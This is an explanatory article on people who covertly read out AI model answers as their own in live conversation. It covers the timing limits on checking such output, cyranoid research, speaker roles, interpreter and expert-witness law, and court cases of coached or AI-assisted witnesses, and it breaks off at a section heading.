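# Humans who relay AI output in real time, and who is accountable for it

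## What live relaying is and how it works

Live relaying is saying an AI model's output aloud, or acting on it, during an exchange with another person, as one's own contribution and with little or no change. The model is usually a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to the text it receives. The person who passes on the output is the relayer, and whoever receives it, such as a judge, examiner, interviewer or customer, is the listener. People spoke one another's words in this way long before they spoke a machine's. Psychologists had built and tested the machine version by 2015, when chatbots were still too poor to make it useful.

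Suppose a client on a video call asks an engineer why the new footbridge will be steel and not concrete. A phone on the desk picks up the question, and a few seconds later an AI model's answer of about sixty words appears on the engineer's screen: steel is lighter, so the foundations can be smaller, and a crane can lift the whole span into place in one night. The engineer reads it aloud, and the client hears a competent answer in a familiar voice. The answer may be true, but the model had no access to the engineer's reasons for choosing steel.

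### The chain from question to answer

Relaying starts when a microphone in a phone, laptop or pair of smart glasses picks up the listener's voice, or a program takes the sound directly from the video call. The relayer starts the program beforehand and may load it with background, such as a CV or a price list, and then only has to look attentive while the listener asks a question.

Speech-recognition software then turns the sound into text, which the model answers. Relayers seldom stop to correct this transcript, so a garbled name or a missing "not" may lead the model to answer a different question from the one the listener asked. While the model is answering, the relayer can at most press a key for another version or a shorter one.

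The answer then appears in a window over the call, on a phone beside the keyboard or on the lens of the glasses, or a synthetic voice reads it into an earpiece. The relayer has to take it in while appearing to think, and then say it aloud. According to *The Body That Speaks* (Gillespie and Corti, 2016), when a person repeats words from an earpiece, the source provides the wording, and the person provides the gaze, face, gestures, posture and part of the vocal style.

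The relayer can exercise independent judgement only in these last two steps, between seeing the answer and saying it. Independent judgement here means that the relayer makes their own assessment of the output and has a real possibility of changing or rejecting it.

### How much time is left for thought

*Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) puts the usual gap between one person's turn and the next in conversation at about 200 milliseconds, roughly the length of a syllable. The gap varies somewhat by language. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, a review, cites a ten-language comparison of replies to yes-or-no questions in which the gap averaged 208 milliseconds overall, 7 for Japanese speakers and 469 for Danish speakers.

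Preparing a single word takes upwards of 600 milliseconds, and preparing a whole sentence from scratch takes well over a second, according to Levinson (2023), in *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*. People can reply in 200 milliseconds because they start planning their reply while the other person is still talking. A relayer loses that head start because the model needs all or most of the question, and the relayer has nothing to say until the model has produced something.

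Listeners read meaning into a pause before a reply. Levinson and Torreira report that in recorded conversations, gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before unwelcome replies such as refusals, and that in experiments a gap of 600 milliseconds was enough to make people expect an unwelcome reply. They cite a telephone caller who asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, waits two seconds, and then supplies the "no" himself. These figures come mostly from everyday talk. An interviewer who has just asked a hard question will forgive a longer pause, and a relayer can fill it with an "um" or by repeating the question. But this only covers the wait for the text to arrive, and leaves the relayer no time to check it.

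Reading speed is the next limit. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. The average for reading aloud, from 77 studies, was 183. The engineer's sixty words therefore take about 15 seconds to read silently and just under 20 to read aloud. An engineer who read the whole answer before speaking would keep the client waiting in silence for those 15 seconds.

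The engineer can instead start reading aloud immediately, with the eyes a little ahead of the voice. At Brysbaert's average speeds, the eyes finish the answer less than five seconds before the voice does, and that lead builds only after the engineer starts speaking. At 150 words a minute, an ordinary pace for an audiobook, the same answer takes 24 seconds to speak, and the eyes can finish nine seconds early. A slow reader may have no lead, because Brysbaert puts most adults' silent reading speed between 175 and 300 words a minute, and the bottom of that range is below the average speed of reading aloud. Many programs also show the model's text as it is generated, so the engineer may be speaking the first sentence before the model has written the last one.

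An earpiece leaves even less time. The speaker has to repeat speech while still listening to it, a skill psychologists have studied since the late 1950s as speech shadowing. Language Log's *Close verbal shadowing* reproduces the summary of a 1985 review by the psychologist William Marslen-Wilson, who tested 65 students. A quarter of the women could repeat connected prose accurately at a delay of 250 to 300 milliseconds, while the other women and all the men needed more than 500 on average. Marslen-Wilson could tell from their mistakes that both groups were following the grammar and meaning as they went. The fastest ones, though, began to pronounce words before they were fully aware of what the words were. They understood what they were saying, but had no time between understanding a phrase and saying it to decide not to say it.

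Ordinary talk is harder to repeat than prose. In *The multimodal facilitation effect in human communication* (Drijvers and Holler, 2022), 36 Dutch speakers shadowed half-minute stretches of unscripted conversation. They lagged 1.3 to 1.4 seconds behind and got 36 to 39 per cent of the words wrong or left them out. These errors would matter less for a relayer than the rate suggests, because the count included every stutter and hesitation, most errors were omissions, and a listener without the script cannot tell that a word is missing. The volunteers also had only a couple of practice clips for each version of the task. Errors rose with the speed of the speech, so a synthetic voice at a steady, moderate pace is probably easier to follow than casual conversation. At 150 words a minute, a lag of 1.4 seconds is only three or four words, too few to show where a sentence is going.

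Shadowing gets easier with practice, though it does not become more thoughtful. Gillespie and Corti write that their expert shadowers can keep up such conversations for long periods, which the shadowers attribute to not having to think about what to say. Corti (2015), in the doctoral thesis *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication*, explains that a practised shadower can turn this freed attention to facial expressions and gestures, so that they match the words.

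Relayers can still use some independent judgement. One who knows the subject can quickly catch a gross error, and an engineer who remembers that the real reason for choosing steel was the delivery date can stop mid-sentence. But the engineer then has to compose a new sentence, which takes over a second, and change course in front of the client. Checking a figure or a reference would take minutes. At that moment, it is easier to keep reading.

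### Speaker, composer and principal

The word "speaker" normally covers several roles at once. The sociologist Erving Goffman separated three of them in *Forms of Talk* (1981). The animator utters the words, the author chooses them, and the principal is committed to the position they express. Plainer names for these roles are speaker, composer and principal.

When a press secretary reads out a statement on a new tariff, the press secretary is only the speaker, the aide who drafted it is the composer, and the government is the principal. Everybody in the briefing room knows this, so nobody thinks the press secretary set the tariff, even if it turns out to be a blunder. In a chat between friends, each person usually fills all three roles, and people assume this unless they have a reason not to.

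In the footbridge call, the engineer is the speaker and the model is the composer. The client also takes the engineer to be the principal, and Goffman's idea of the principal has two sides. EMCA Wiki, a reference site for researchers who study conversation, describes the principal as the one whose ideas, beliefs or sentiments the words express. *Participation* (Goodwin 2004) describes the principal as the party who bears social responsibility for the words. In most talk both descriptions fit the same person, but a relayer can be answerable for a statement without ever having held the opinion it expresses. The engineer may have had no belief about lifting the span in one night until the sentence came up on the screen, but if the client then books a crane for one night, the client will still hold the engineer to that statement.

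Relaying is open when someone has told the listener about it, and covert when the listener does not know it is happening in the current exchange. A client who vaguely knows that engineers use AI, but not that this answer came from a model, is still being relayed to covertly. When relaying is covert, the client assumes the engineer fills all three roles and is wrong about who composed the words. A client who knows where the wording came from can discount it or ask whether the engineer agrees.

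### From cyranoids to language models

Actors, newsreaders with teleprompters and politicians with speechwriters all deliver other people's words. Gillespie and Corti point out that these arrangements are one-way, since a script cannot adapt to a question from the audience. In live relaying, the words can change in response to what the other person says. Its best-known precursor is in Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, where the poet Cyrano feeds lines to Christian, a handsome and tongue-tied nobleman, who uses them to court Roxane.

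Stanley Milgram, the American psychologist famous for his experiments on obedience to authority, turned the plot into a research method. Corti, who worked through Milgram's papers at Yale, dates the first trials to November 1977, in a graduate course on mass media at the City University of New York. Milgram and his students took turns sitting in a separate room and speaking into a microphone. An FM transmitter carried the words to an earphone, and the person wearing it repeated them to someone face to face. A second microphone carried the replies back to the hidden speaker. Milgram called this combination of one person's words and another person's body a cyranoid. In a 1983 letter, he linked it to his obedience experiments, in which one person told another what to do rather than what to say.

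In one pilot study, Milgram spoke through boys of 11 and 12 while panels of teachers interviewed them to judge their intelligence. By his account, no teacher came close to guessing what was going on, though one noticed an earpiece and thought the boy might be hard of hearing. In a filmed demonstration, Milgram told a woman that her conversation partner was merely repeating a hidden person's words, and she refused to believe it until the partner showed her the radio. This single case suggests that a listener can be told about the relaying and still not believe it.

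Milgram also wanted to study a middle ground, in which the person with the earphone could choose when to stop repeating the source's words and speak independently. He proposed this in a 1979 grant application to the US National Science Foundation. The foundation turned him down twice, mainly because its reviewers thought the technique was clever but lacked a clear research question. Corti found no sign that he ever ran the study. Milgram died in December 1984 without publishing anything on cyranoids.

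Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie, at the London School of Economics, revived the method some thirty years later and then replaced the hidden human with a chatbot. They called the result an echoborg, a person whose words come wholly or partly from a computer program. *A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) describes the equipment for spoken conversation, an early form of the relay chain. A concealed wireless microphone picked up the participant's voice. Speech-recognition software was too slow and inaccurate, so a researcher in the next room quickly typed the words into the chatbot, paraphrasing when the participant spoke for too long. The researcher then read the chatbot's reply into a microphone, and a trained shadower heard it through an earpiece and repeated it to the participant.

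In four randomly chosen conversations, the average delay between the end of the participant's remark and the start of the reply was 5.15 seconds, about 25 times the usual gap. But few of the people who met an echoborg without warning suspected a machine, though they tended to find the person odd. Chatbots at the time matched patterns or reused old conversations, and could not follow a conversation for long.

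Gillespie and Corti predicted in 2016 that people might soon have routine access to "in-ear cognitive support". The missing part was software that could produce answers to fit the question. Language models could do this, and they became widely available with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. By then, speech recognition was good enough to replace the typist. Consumer tools now combine all the steps in one program on a phone or laptop, so the relayer doesn't need a confederate in the next room. Software can keep reducing its share of those five seconds, but the relayer still reads at about four words a second.

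## How to tell relaying from taking advice

A person can use a model in the middle of a conversation without relaying it. On the footbridge call, the engineer could have the model look up just the densities of steel and concrete. Steel is more than three times as dense, but a steel span needs so much less material that it comes out lighter. The engineer would have to know this to get from the model's two figures to the right answer.

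The engineer could also ask for advice. The model lists six considerations, and the engineer drops two that do not apply to this site, adds the delivery date, and explains the choice in their own words. Or the screen could show three finished answers, and the engineer picks one to say. Or it could show one answer, which the engineer reads out word for word.

These uses range from looking up a fact to relaying verbatim, and the person decides less at each step. Someone who looks up a fact decides which fact is missing and what follows from it. Someone who weighs advice still decides what goes into the answer. Someone who chooses among suggested lines decides only which one to say. If the engineer chose steel because of the delivery date and all three suggested lines are about weight, the engineer can only pick the best of three wrong answers. Someone who reads out the only line on the screen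 decides, at most, whether to speak.

The client also learns less about the engineer at each step. When the engineer builds an answer from advice, the client can see what the engineer thinks is important, but very little of that shows in a line read off the screen.

### The test of independent judgement

The scale mostly measures how much of the wording comes from the model, which can be a misleading sign of whether the speaker has assessed the answer. An engineer who has checked the model's answer against the drawings may read it out verbatim because it is well put. Another may glance at a false answer and repeat it in their own words, sounding more independent without having assessed it.

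A better test is whether the person would have noticed and rejected a bad output. If the model had written that steel never rusts, and the engineer would have repeated it to the client, the engineer is relaying. Correct outputs can't settle the question, because an engineer who reads out ten correct answers may have judged all ten or none of them.

To pass, the person needs the knowledge and time to notice the error before speaking, and the freedom to say something else. A sales worker whose employer insists on the screen's wording cannot reject a mistake even after spotting it. The rejection also has to depend on what is wrong with the output. Someone who distrusts the model and ignores half its answers at random will reject some bad ones, but only by luck.

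Passing this test is a matter of degree. An engineer who would stop at "steel never rusts" might still read out the wrong lifting capacity for a crane, so it helps to specify the error. An employer could measure this by slipping false answers into a practice session and counting how many the worker says aloud. A listener in a real conversation can rarely do that and has to rely on follow-up questions.

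### Interpreters and the "language conduit"

US criminal courts already have rules about people who pass on someone else's words. The Sixth Amendment to the Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, which in practice means to cross-examine them. If a border officer testifies about what a suspect said through an interpreter, and the interpreter never comes to court, the judge has to decide whether the officer heard the suspect's statement or the interpreter's.

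The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, dealt with this in *United States v. Nazemian* (1991). It held that an interpreter can be a mere "language conduit", in which case the words count as the original speaker's. A defendant then has no complaint about the missing interpreter, because she "cannot claim that she was denied the opportunity to confront herself". Judges decide this case by case, and the District Court of the Virgin Islands' *United States v. Saldana-Sanchez* (2023) lists the four factors they use:

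- which side supplied the interpreter;
- whether the interpreter had any motive to mislead or distort;
- the interpreter's qualifications and language skill;
- whether later actions were consistent with the statements as translated.

Courts have applied these factors leniently. In *United States v. Garcia* (Alarcon, 1994), the Ninth Circuit let a drug agent testify about what an interpreter had translated, even though the interpreter was one of the defendants' co-conspirators in a cocaine deal. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Romo-Chavez* (2012), an officer had translated for a colleague during a border interview, and the defendant blamed the officer's Spanish for inconsistencies in his story. The court accepted that the officer's Spanish was good enough for questions such as where the defendant lived and where he was going.

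The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida and two neighbouring states, takes the opposite view. It held in *United States v. Charles* (2013) that the interpreter's translation is a separate statement from the defendant's, and that the defendant has a right to question the interpreter about it. Ross, in a comment for the University of Chicago Law Review, illustrates why this could matter. An officer testifies that a suspect admitted, through an interpreter, to knowing that his car was "loaded", and only the interpreter can say whether the suspect meant with drugs or with petrol.

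One way to fit a relayer into this doctrine is to treat the engineer as the interpreter and the model as the original speaker. Since the engineer changed nothing, they would count as a conduit, and the words would be the model's. But the doctrine works because the original speaker is a person who can answer for the words, which a model cannot do.

The other way is to treat the model as the engineer's interpreter. This fits an engineer who speaks through translation software, or who gives the model their own reasons and asks it to phrase them clearly. The Delaware Courts expect their interpreters to convey every element of a message "without adding, omitting, editing, simplifying, or embellishing". The footbridge call does not fit, because the engineer gave the model no reasons to translate and the model supplied the whole message.

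The four factors are still useful for assessing a relayed answer. The engineer, or the engineer's employer, supplied the model. The model has no grudge against the client, but a steel company could set up a model to recommend steel. People can measure a model's accuracy on a given subject. If the engineer later orders a crane for one night, that is a reason to treat the statement as the engineer's own, but it doesn't prove that the engineer judged the statement before making it.

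### Experts who only pass on a finding

Courts apply a second test to expert witnesses, which is closer to the test of independent judgement. Experts may base their opinions partly on what other people have told them, but prosecutors may not use an expert to get an absent witness's statement into evidence. Wilkinson (2009) wrote for the Fourth Circuit in *United States v. Johnson* that the question is whether the expert is "giving an independent judgment or merely acting as a transmitter".

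The experts in that case, two police officers, told the jury that "tickets" and "T-shirts" in tapped phone calls were code words for drugs. They had drawn partly on interviews with informants, but they could also explain their reasoning from the calls themselves, in which the callers discussed buying and selling large numbers of tickets without ever mentioning a show, a seat or a date. Under cross-examination, one of them conceded that in some calls "tickets" just meant tickets. The court found that both had given their own judgement. Wilkinson contrasted them with an expert in an earlier case, *United States v. Mejia*, who testified that a gang "taxed" outsiders for dealing drugs in its bars, which he knew because a gang member in custody had told him.

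The Supreme Court's *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) shows that an opinion presented as "independent" can still relay someone else's findings. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at a state crime laboratory, tested substances that police had found with Jason Smith. She left the laboratory before the trial, so the prosecution called another analyst, Greggory Longoni, to give an "independent opinion". Longoni, who had not tested the substances, read Rast's notes and report, told the jury what tests she had run, and reached the same conclusions. The Court said he had become "Rast's mouthpiece". It held that her statements supported his opinion only if they were true, so the prosecution was using them as evidence of the facts. Smith had a right to confront Rast only if her records were also "testimonial", which depends mainly on why she made them, and the Court left that question to the Arizona courts.

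Longoni was a qualified analyst, so he could have noticed if Rast's notes described the wrong test for marijuana, but not if she had never run the test. A relayer may be in the same position. An engineer can use general knowledge to reject a bad argument about foundations, but cannot tell from the screen whether a crane capacity or a quoted regulation is real.

Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result in *Smith* but objected strongly to the reasoning. He argued that experts have always relied on facts they did not observe themselves, and could hardly work otherwise. The majority accepted part of this, saying that ordinary reference material such as books, journals and scientific studies will raise no serious problem under the Sixth Amendment. Independent judgement can't require people to verify everything they repeat. An engineer may take the density of steel from a published table, because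 the engineer's own contribution is what they do with that figure.

### A composer that nobody can put under oath

An engineer who can explain the choice of steel from the drawings alone resembles the officers in *Johnson*, while Longoni is the better comparison for one who has only the screen to go on. But the comparison fails in two places.

Because Rast was a person, Arizona could have called her to court, where Smith's lawyer could have questioned her under oath about what she did and why she left the laboratory. Nobody can question a model this way, since it cannot swear an oath or go to prison for perjury. In 2007, the Fourth Circuit held in *United States v. Washington* that the results of a computer-run blood-alcohol analysis were not the statement of any person, so the right to confront witnesses did not apply to them. People can still test a model as they would an instrument, for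 example by putting the same question to it fifty times or by examining the log of what it received. Asking the model why it gave an answer is less useful, since it will write a new explanation that may not describe how it produced the answer.

The other difference is that the model is still available while the listener asks questions. When the prosecutor asked Longoni whether Rast had checked for contamination, he replied, "According to the notes, yes," which made it clear that he was relying on her notes. A relayer with a live model can read out a new, confident answer to every follow-up, so the listener questions the model without knowing it. Cross-examination tests the relayer's own judgement only when the relayer has to answer without the model.

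### Understanding, belief and commitment

Whether relayers understand their words is a separate question from whether they believe them, as two thought experiments help show. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself shut in a room with sheets of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to send symbols back. The rules are so good that his answers could pass for a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English, in the normal way. To the people outside, both sets of answers are equally good, but he understands no Chinese.

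Searle was attacking the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands, which philosophers still argue about. The simpler point for relaying is that the fluent answers of the man in the room are no evidence that he understands them. He also fails the test of independent judgement completely, because he would follow a misprint in the rule book and send out nonsense.

Most relayers understand more than this, because they know the language and often something about the subject. Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands stories in English fully, in French less well, in German even less, and in Chinese not at all. An engineer reading out an answer about foundations understands it almost fully, while a salesperson reading out an answer about drug interactions may understand much less.

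Some of Searle's critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all the rules and symbols, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand Chinese. A relayer could borrow the critics' reply and say that the engineer and the model together gave the client a competent answer. That may satisfy a client who only wants a sound bridge, but it won't satisfy an examiner who wants to know what the candidate understands.

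Tebben's *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm* quotes in full a 2007 example about belief from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Stella is a devout creationist who teaches nine- and ten-year-olds. She recognises that the scientific evidence for evolution is overwhelming and thinks a teacher has a duty to present what the evidence supports. So she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she doesn't believe it.

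Many philosophers agree with Lackey that Stella does nothing wrong in saying this. Lackey also holds that Stella's pupils can gain knowledge from it. Zimmerman (2008), in a review of Lackey's book *Learning from Words*, explains that on this view a person's reliability as a speaker is what matters, whatever they are like as a believer.

Stella could pass the test of independent judgement because she knows the evidence and would notice if a textbook got it badly wrong. The engineer may be in the reverse position, believing the line about the crane as soon as it appears but having no grounds for it except the screen. So a relayer who says "I sincerely believed it" has not shown that they judged it.

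Tebben argues that Stella is committed to the truth of what she tells the class even though she does not believe it. The engineer is committed to the one-night lift in the same way.

The philosopher John Turri objects that Stella speaks only for her school, much as an advertising copywriter who writes that a toothpaste freshens breath is making the toothpaste company's claim. Tebben replies with the example of Bruno, who speaks only for himself. Bruno is depressed, and he can see that his life is going well and tells his wife that he has a happy future, though he cannot bring himself to believe it. Turri's objection fits some relayers, such as a call-centre worker whose customers know that the company writes the lines, but not the engineer. The client asked for the engineer's reasons, and the model has no position on this bridge for the engineer to represent.

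Turri also ran experiments in which people read stories like Stella's. Most said the speaker believed what she had said, even when the story stated that she did not. Tebben points out that this does not refute Lackey, who stipulates that Stella lacks the belief. But the results suggest that people find it hard to separate making a statement from believing it, which would help a covert relayer.

Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission* discusses another criticism of the example, that someone earlier in the chain, such as the scientists who studied the fossils, does know what Stella is teaching. A relayed answer may have no such person behind it. People who knew about bridges wrote much of the text the model learned from, but the sentence about lifting this span in one night is new, and possibly nobody has ever known it to be true.

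### The argument from scripts and teleprompters

Defenders of relaying can point out that people have always spoken words that others wrote for them. The argument goes like this:

1. Someone who reads from a script, a teleprompter or a colleague's note is saying words that another person chose.
2. Listeners accept this, and treat the words as those of the speaker or the speaker's organisation.
3. Relaying differs only in that a machine chose the words.
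4. It makes no difference to the listener whether a person or a machine chose them.
5. So listeners have no more reason to object to relaying than to a script.

The first premise is true but leaves out what happens before the reading. A minister who reads a speech from a teleprompter has usually seen a draft, and may have cut a paragraph or argued about a figure the night before. The minister can read mechanically because they have already exercised judgement. A relayer first sees the words a few seconds before saying them.

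The second premise holds only in some settings. Television viewers know that newsreaders read, and they are not trying to find out whether the newsreader could have written the bulletin. But reading from a colleague's note in an oral exam was already cheating long before language models existed.

The third premise is the weakest, because a model, unlike a script, can respond to new questions. A reporter who doubts that the minister understands a policy can ask about something the speech doesn't cover, but a relayer who is asked the same question can just read another answer off the screen. A colleague who passes notes during the meeting is a closer match, because they can also respond to what the client says. But that colleague may know the real reason for choosing steel, and the client can call them the next day to ask.

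The fourth premise is easier to defend. Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words*, another review of Lackey's book, describes her view that hearers learn from a speaker's words and not from the speaker's beliefs. If so, a true answer from a reliable model is worth having, and it may be better than a note from a careless colleague. But a colleague who writes a note has judged the answer before the client hears it, whereas nobody has judged a model's answer that a relayer reads out unchecked. The client also asked why this engineer chose steel, and even a perfect account of steel's advantages would be a false answer if the engineer chose it because of the delivery date.

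The argument does refute the view that reading out a machine's words is wrong in itself. An engineer who expects the question can have a model draft an answer the day before, correct it against the drawings, tell the client where the wording came from, and then read it aloud with as clear a conscience as the minister.

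## Witnesses who are fed answers

A witness in an English court may not have a model draft her answers, even the day before she testifies, though an engineer may do so before a meeting. Suppose a woman saw a van hit a cyclist, and a lawyer asks her whether the van was indicating. A model could write a fluent and possibly correct answer, but the court is asking her because she, unlike the model, was in the street. If she has forgotten, she should say so in her evidence.

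A witness to facts therefore has to be speaker, composer and principal. Judges and juries use questions to find out how far they can trust that person's memory, especially when there are few documents. In the High Court's *UAB Business Enterprise & Anor v Oneta Limited & Ors* (2026), Judge Agnello followed an earlier ruling that judges in cases with few documents should look at how plausible and consistent a witness's account is, and at how the witness performs in the box, especially under challenge. When somebody else supplies the answers, the judge is unknowingly assessing that person's account.

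### Familiarisation and coaching

The leading English case on preparing witnesses is *R v Momodou and Limani* (2005), which followed a disturbance at an immigration centre run by the security company Group 4. The prosecution relied heavily on evidence from Group 4's custody officers, and the company's solicitors had arranged training for some of them before the trial. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions because the jury had heard about the training and the trial judge had harshly criticised it. The court also restated the rule that nobody may train or coach a witness for a criminal trial.

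Familiarisation is still allowed. The law firm Reed Smith describes this as helping a witness understand the process and courtroom procedure without influencing the substance of the evidence. Someone may tell the woman who saw the van where she will stand and who will question her. Asking her about the indicator and suggesting a better way to phrase her answer would be coaching. Dechert, another law firm, says the same rule applies in civil cases.

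The Court of Appeal's *R v FGD* (2026) reproduces Lord Justice Judge's reasoning in *Momodou* about the dangers of training witnesses. An honest witness may, perhaps unconsciously, shift the emphasis of an account to fit what seems a better memory of the event. A dishonest witness will quickly work out how to improve a story. Lord Justice Judge thought these dangers were present even in one-to-one training with someone who had no connection to the facts. His reasoning does not depend on the coach having a motive or knowing what happened, so it also applies to a chatbot.

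American lawyers have more freedom to rehearse a witness before the testimony, but they may not supply answers during it.

### The smart glasses in *Oneta*

In January 2026, Laimonas Jakstys gave evidence at the High Court in London in a dispute over who owned Oneta, a small property company. He said a builder, Liudas Prusinskis, had wrongly replaced him as director. Prusinskis said Jakstys had agreed to hand over the company and had signed a settlement agreement in May 2022, but Jakstys denied signing it.

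Jakstys spoke through an interpreter, and from the first few questions he paused for some time after she had finished translating. Sarah Walker, the barrister questioning him, told the judge she could hear interference from around him. She asked whether he could take off his glasses, since she knew smart glasses existed. The interpreter, sitting next to him, had heard it too. The judge told him to remove the glasses. A few questions later, the phone in his inside jacket pocket began to play the voice of someone talking to him. The judge had him hand both devices to his solicitor.

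Jakstys let the lawyers check his phone, and a photograph of the call log showed that he had rung a contact named "abra kadabra" six times that day. The last call was at 1.27 p.m., three minutes before he was due in the witness box. He said the contact was a taxi driver he was calling to say he did not know when he would finish, but he could not remember why he had needed to say so repeatedly. Two days after he first finished giving evidence, his barrister told the court that Jakstys had reported being robbed of both his phones and his passport, but Jakstys produced no police report.

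He also said he thought the voice from his phone was ChatGPT. Agnello did not believe him. She found that the last call had stayed connected to his glasses while he was giving evidence, and that someone had been helping him with his replies. Walker argued that this was Paulius Miliauskas, a Lithuanian lawyer who was the only person watching by video link, but the judge decided she did not need to identify the person. *Oneta* is therefore a case of coaching by a person on a phone call, and only the witness blamed an AI model. Jakstys was in the same position as Milgram's cyranoids, except that he received his answers by phone instead of radio. Blaming ChatGPT could have helped him only if the program had started by accident, because answers from a model would not have been his own either.

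Without the glasses, Jakstys hesitated, often asked for questions to be repeated, and kept returning to a prepared story. His barrister suggested that he might have misunderstood the interpreter, but Agnello rejected that explanation. She also found that other people had prepared his written statements, which were full of arguments he could not explain. She rejected all of his evidence.

This probably did him serious damage, because he had a strong argument about the documents. A forensic examiner instructed by both sides had found "very strong evidence" that the settlement agreement was not genuine, although she thought the signature was probably his. Agnello preferred the evidence of the three witnesses who said they had watched him sign it, and held that the agreement was binding. According to a Legal Futures news report, *High Court*, Agnello also ordered costs against the losing side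 on the indemnity basis, which means that any doubt about whether a cost was reasonable is resolved in the winners' favour.

Legal Futures also quotes Saara Idelbi, a barrister, who predicted that the next coach would be an AI model and might not cause any interference. Some courts have since banned smart glasses, though mainly because of their cameras. *New York is the first US state to ban smart glasses* (Moon, 2026) reports that the state's ban covers all 1,240 of its state and local courts, and Law360 gives the reason in its title, *NY Courts Ban 'Smart' Glasses Over Secret Recording Abilities*. *England and Wales ban Meta Glasses from courtrooms* (Bonk, 2026) likewise treats the English ban as part of the usual ban on courtroom cameras. *Warum deutsche Gerichte Smart Glasses nicht verbieten* (Köver, 2026) reports that German justice ministries think their existing rules are enough, though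 it lists whispered answers among the risks. Banning smart glasses from courthouses doesn't stop witnesses who testify from home from using them.

### Human coaches in remote testimony

In US civil cases, lawyers can question a witness under oath before the trial in a deposition, usually without a judge in the room. Many depositions moved to video during the COVID-19 pandemic, which made it easier for someone to coach a witness off camera. JD Supra, a legal news site, and Faegre Drinker's *Improper Texting During Remote Testimony Can Result in Significant Consequences* (2022) describe how courts and professional regulators dealt with five cases in which lawyers or litigants contacted witnesses during testimony.

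| Case | What happened | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| *Florida Bar v. James* (2021) | A lawyer texted answers to a witness during a telephone deposition | 91-day suspension |
| *Matter of Claridge* (Arizona, 2022) | A lawyer used chat messages to advise a client under cross-examination in an online divorce trial | 60-day suspension |
| *Bar Counsel v. Rosin* (Massachusetts, 2023) | A lawyer in the same room as the client supplied about 50 answers | Removal from the case and a public reprimand |
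| *NuVasive v. Absolute Medical* (Florida, 2022) | A company president texted a key witness during remote testimony | The judge threw out an arbitration award in the company's favour |
| *Salazar v. City of Phoenix* (Arizona, 2021) | A lawyer texted a witness insults about the opposing lawyer | A financial penalty |

The Massachusetts lawyer fed his client about 50 answers over six hours. They wore masks, citing health concerns, so the opposing lawyer could not see their mouths, and he repeatedly muted his microphone. He was not suspended, while the Florida lawyer was suspended for three months over numerous texts such as "Just say 08/23".

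The difference came largely from how they behaved afterwards. When his opponent heard typing and asked about it, the Florida lawyer said he was only receiving messages from his daughter, then carried on texting the witness. The Massachusetts lawyer admitted what he had done at once. The disciplinary board accepted that he had acted on impulse to protect a vulnerable client from abusive questioning. He had already lost a $65,000 fee and paid $22,000 towards the other side's legal costs. The board warned that it might be less lenient next time.

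The judge in the Massachusetts case also ordered that the jury be allowed to see how much coaching took place. Unlike suspending a lawyer, this addresses the damage to the evidence.

In *NuVasive*, the witness swore that "no unauthorized person can communicate with you while you are giving your testimony". Six minutes earlier, the president had texted the witness to keep the phone on. The judge later compared the messages with the testimony and found that they matched in timing and subject.

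These safeguards assume a human coach. A witness alone with a chatbot could truthfully swear that no unauthorised person was in contact with them. In 2021 a federal court in Louisiana ordered that no lawyer may text, email or message a witness to help with answers, but the quoted order does not mention a witness who asks a program. A chatbot does not hold a licence that could be suspended, so any penalty would have to fall on a person.

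### ChatGPT at a deposition

In *Jones v. Delta Air Lines* (2026), a federal judge in Michigan had to address a witness's suspected use of a chatbot during her deposition. Ms Jones, who had no lawyer, was suing Delta for employment discrimination. According to Berman (2026), a commentary that quotes the ruling at length, the deposition broke down almost as soon as it began. Delta's lawyer noticed that she seemed to be reading from her screen as she answered, and she admitted that she had ChatGPT open. When the lawyer asked whether she was entering the questions into it, she refused to say, claiming attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients.

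Judge Susan DeClercq held an emergency video conference with both sides that morning. Jones told her she was using ChatGPT to know how to proceed legally, as if she had a lawyer there to object to questions. Jones also wanted to record the deposition, saying she needed the recording to take notes because of her disabilities and medical needs. DeClercq told her she could not use ChatGPT, another AI platform, "any other person, any other anything" to help her answer. Jones could not claim the privilege either, because she had no lawyer and was not one herself.

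eDiscovery Today's *Case Where Plaintiff Tried to Use ChatGPT in a Deposition is Dismissed* (2026) reports that Jones acknowledged using ChatGPT to help her respond to questions. The passages that Berman quotes are narrower, since she admits there to having it open and describes it as legal help. They do not show that any particular answer about Delta came from the model.

Her reason deserves some sympathy, because she had no lawyer in the room to object to unfair questions. But as the court in *Salazar* explained, a witness may not confer with a lawyer during a deposition except to decide whether a privilege applies. So the ban on help with answers put Jones in much the same position as a witness with a lawyer. DeClercq's wording leaves open whether Jones could have used a model only to suggest objections. That limit would be hard to enforce, because a program that receives the question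 can write an answer as easily as an objection.

DeClercq later dismissed the case for good, for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. According to eDiscovery Today, Jones had failed to produce documents, answer written questions fully or sign medical authorisations, despite repeated extensions and nearly a year of warnings. The judge saw no point in a fine because Jones had already shown that she could not afford the court fees.

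Suspicion alone can also affect whether a witness may testify remotely. In *Templeton v. Osceola* (2026), a plaintiff in Florida asked to give her deposition remotely. The defendant objected that it could not monitor her use of AI, which she had apparently been using throughout the lawsuit. Berman reports that the judge accepted that she had a good reason for the request, but found the defendant's argument about AI more persuasive. That decision placed a real burden on her if she never intended to use a model while testifying. But a lawyer in the same room can at least see whether she has a screen in front of her.

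*Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois caught a lawyer reading out a chatbot's answers and, at the end of November 2026, banned lawyers and self-represented litigants from using AI during trial. The ban would cover a self-represented litigant who gives evidence at trial.

### Rehearsing with a chatbot before the trial

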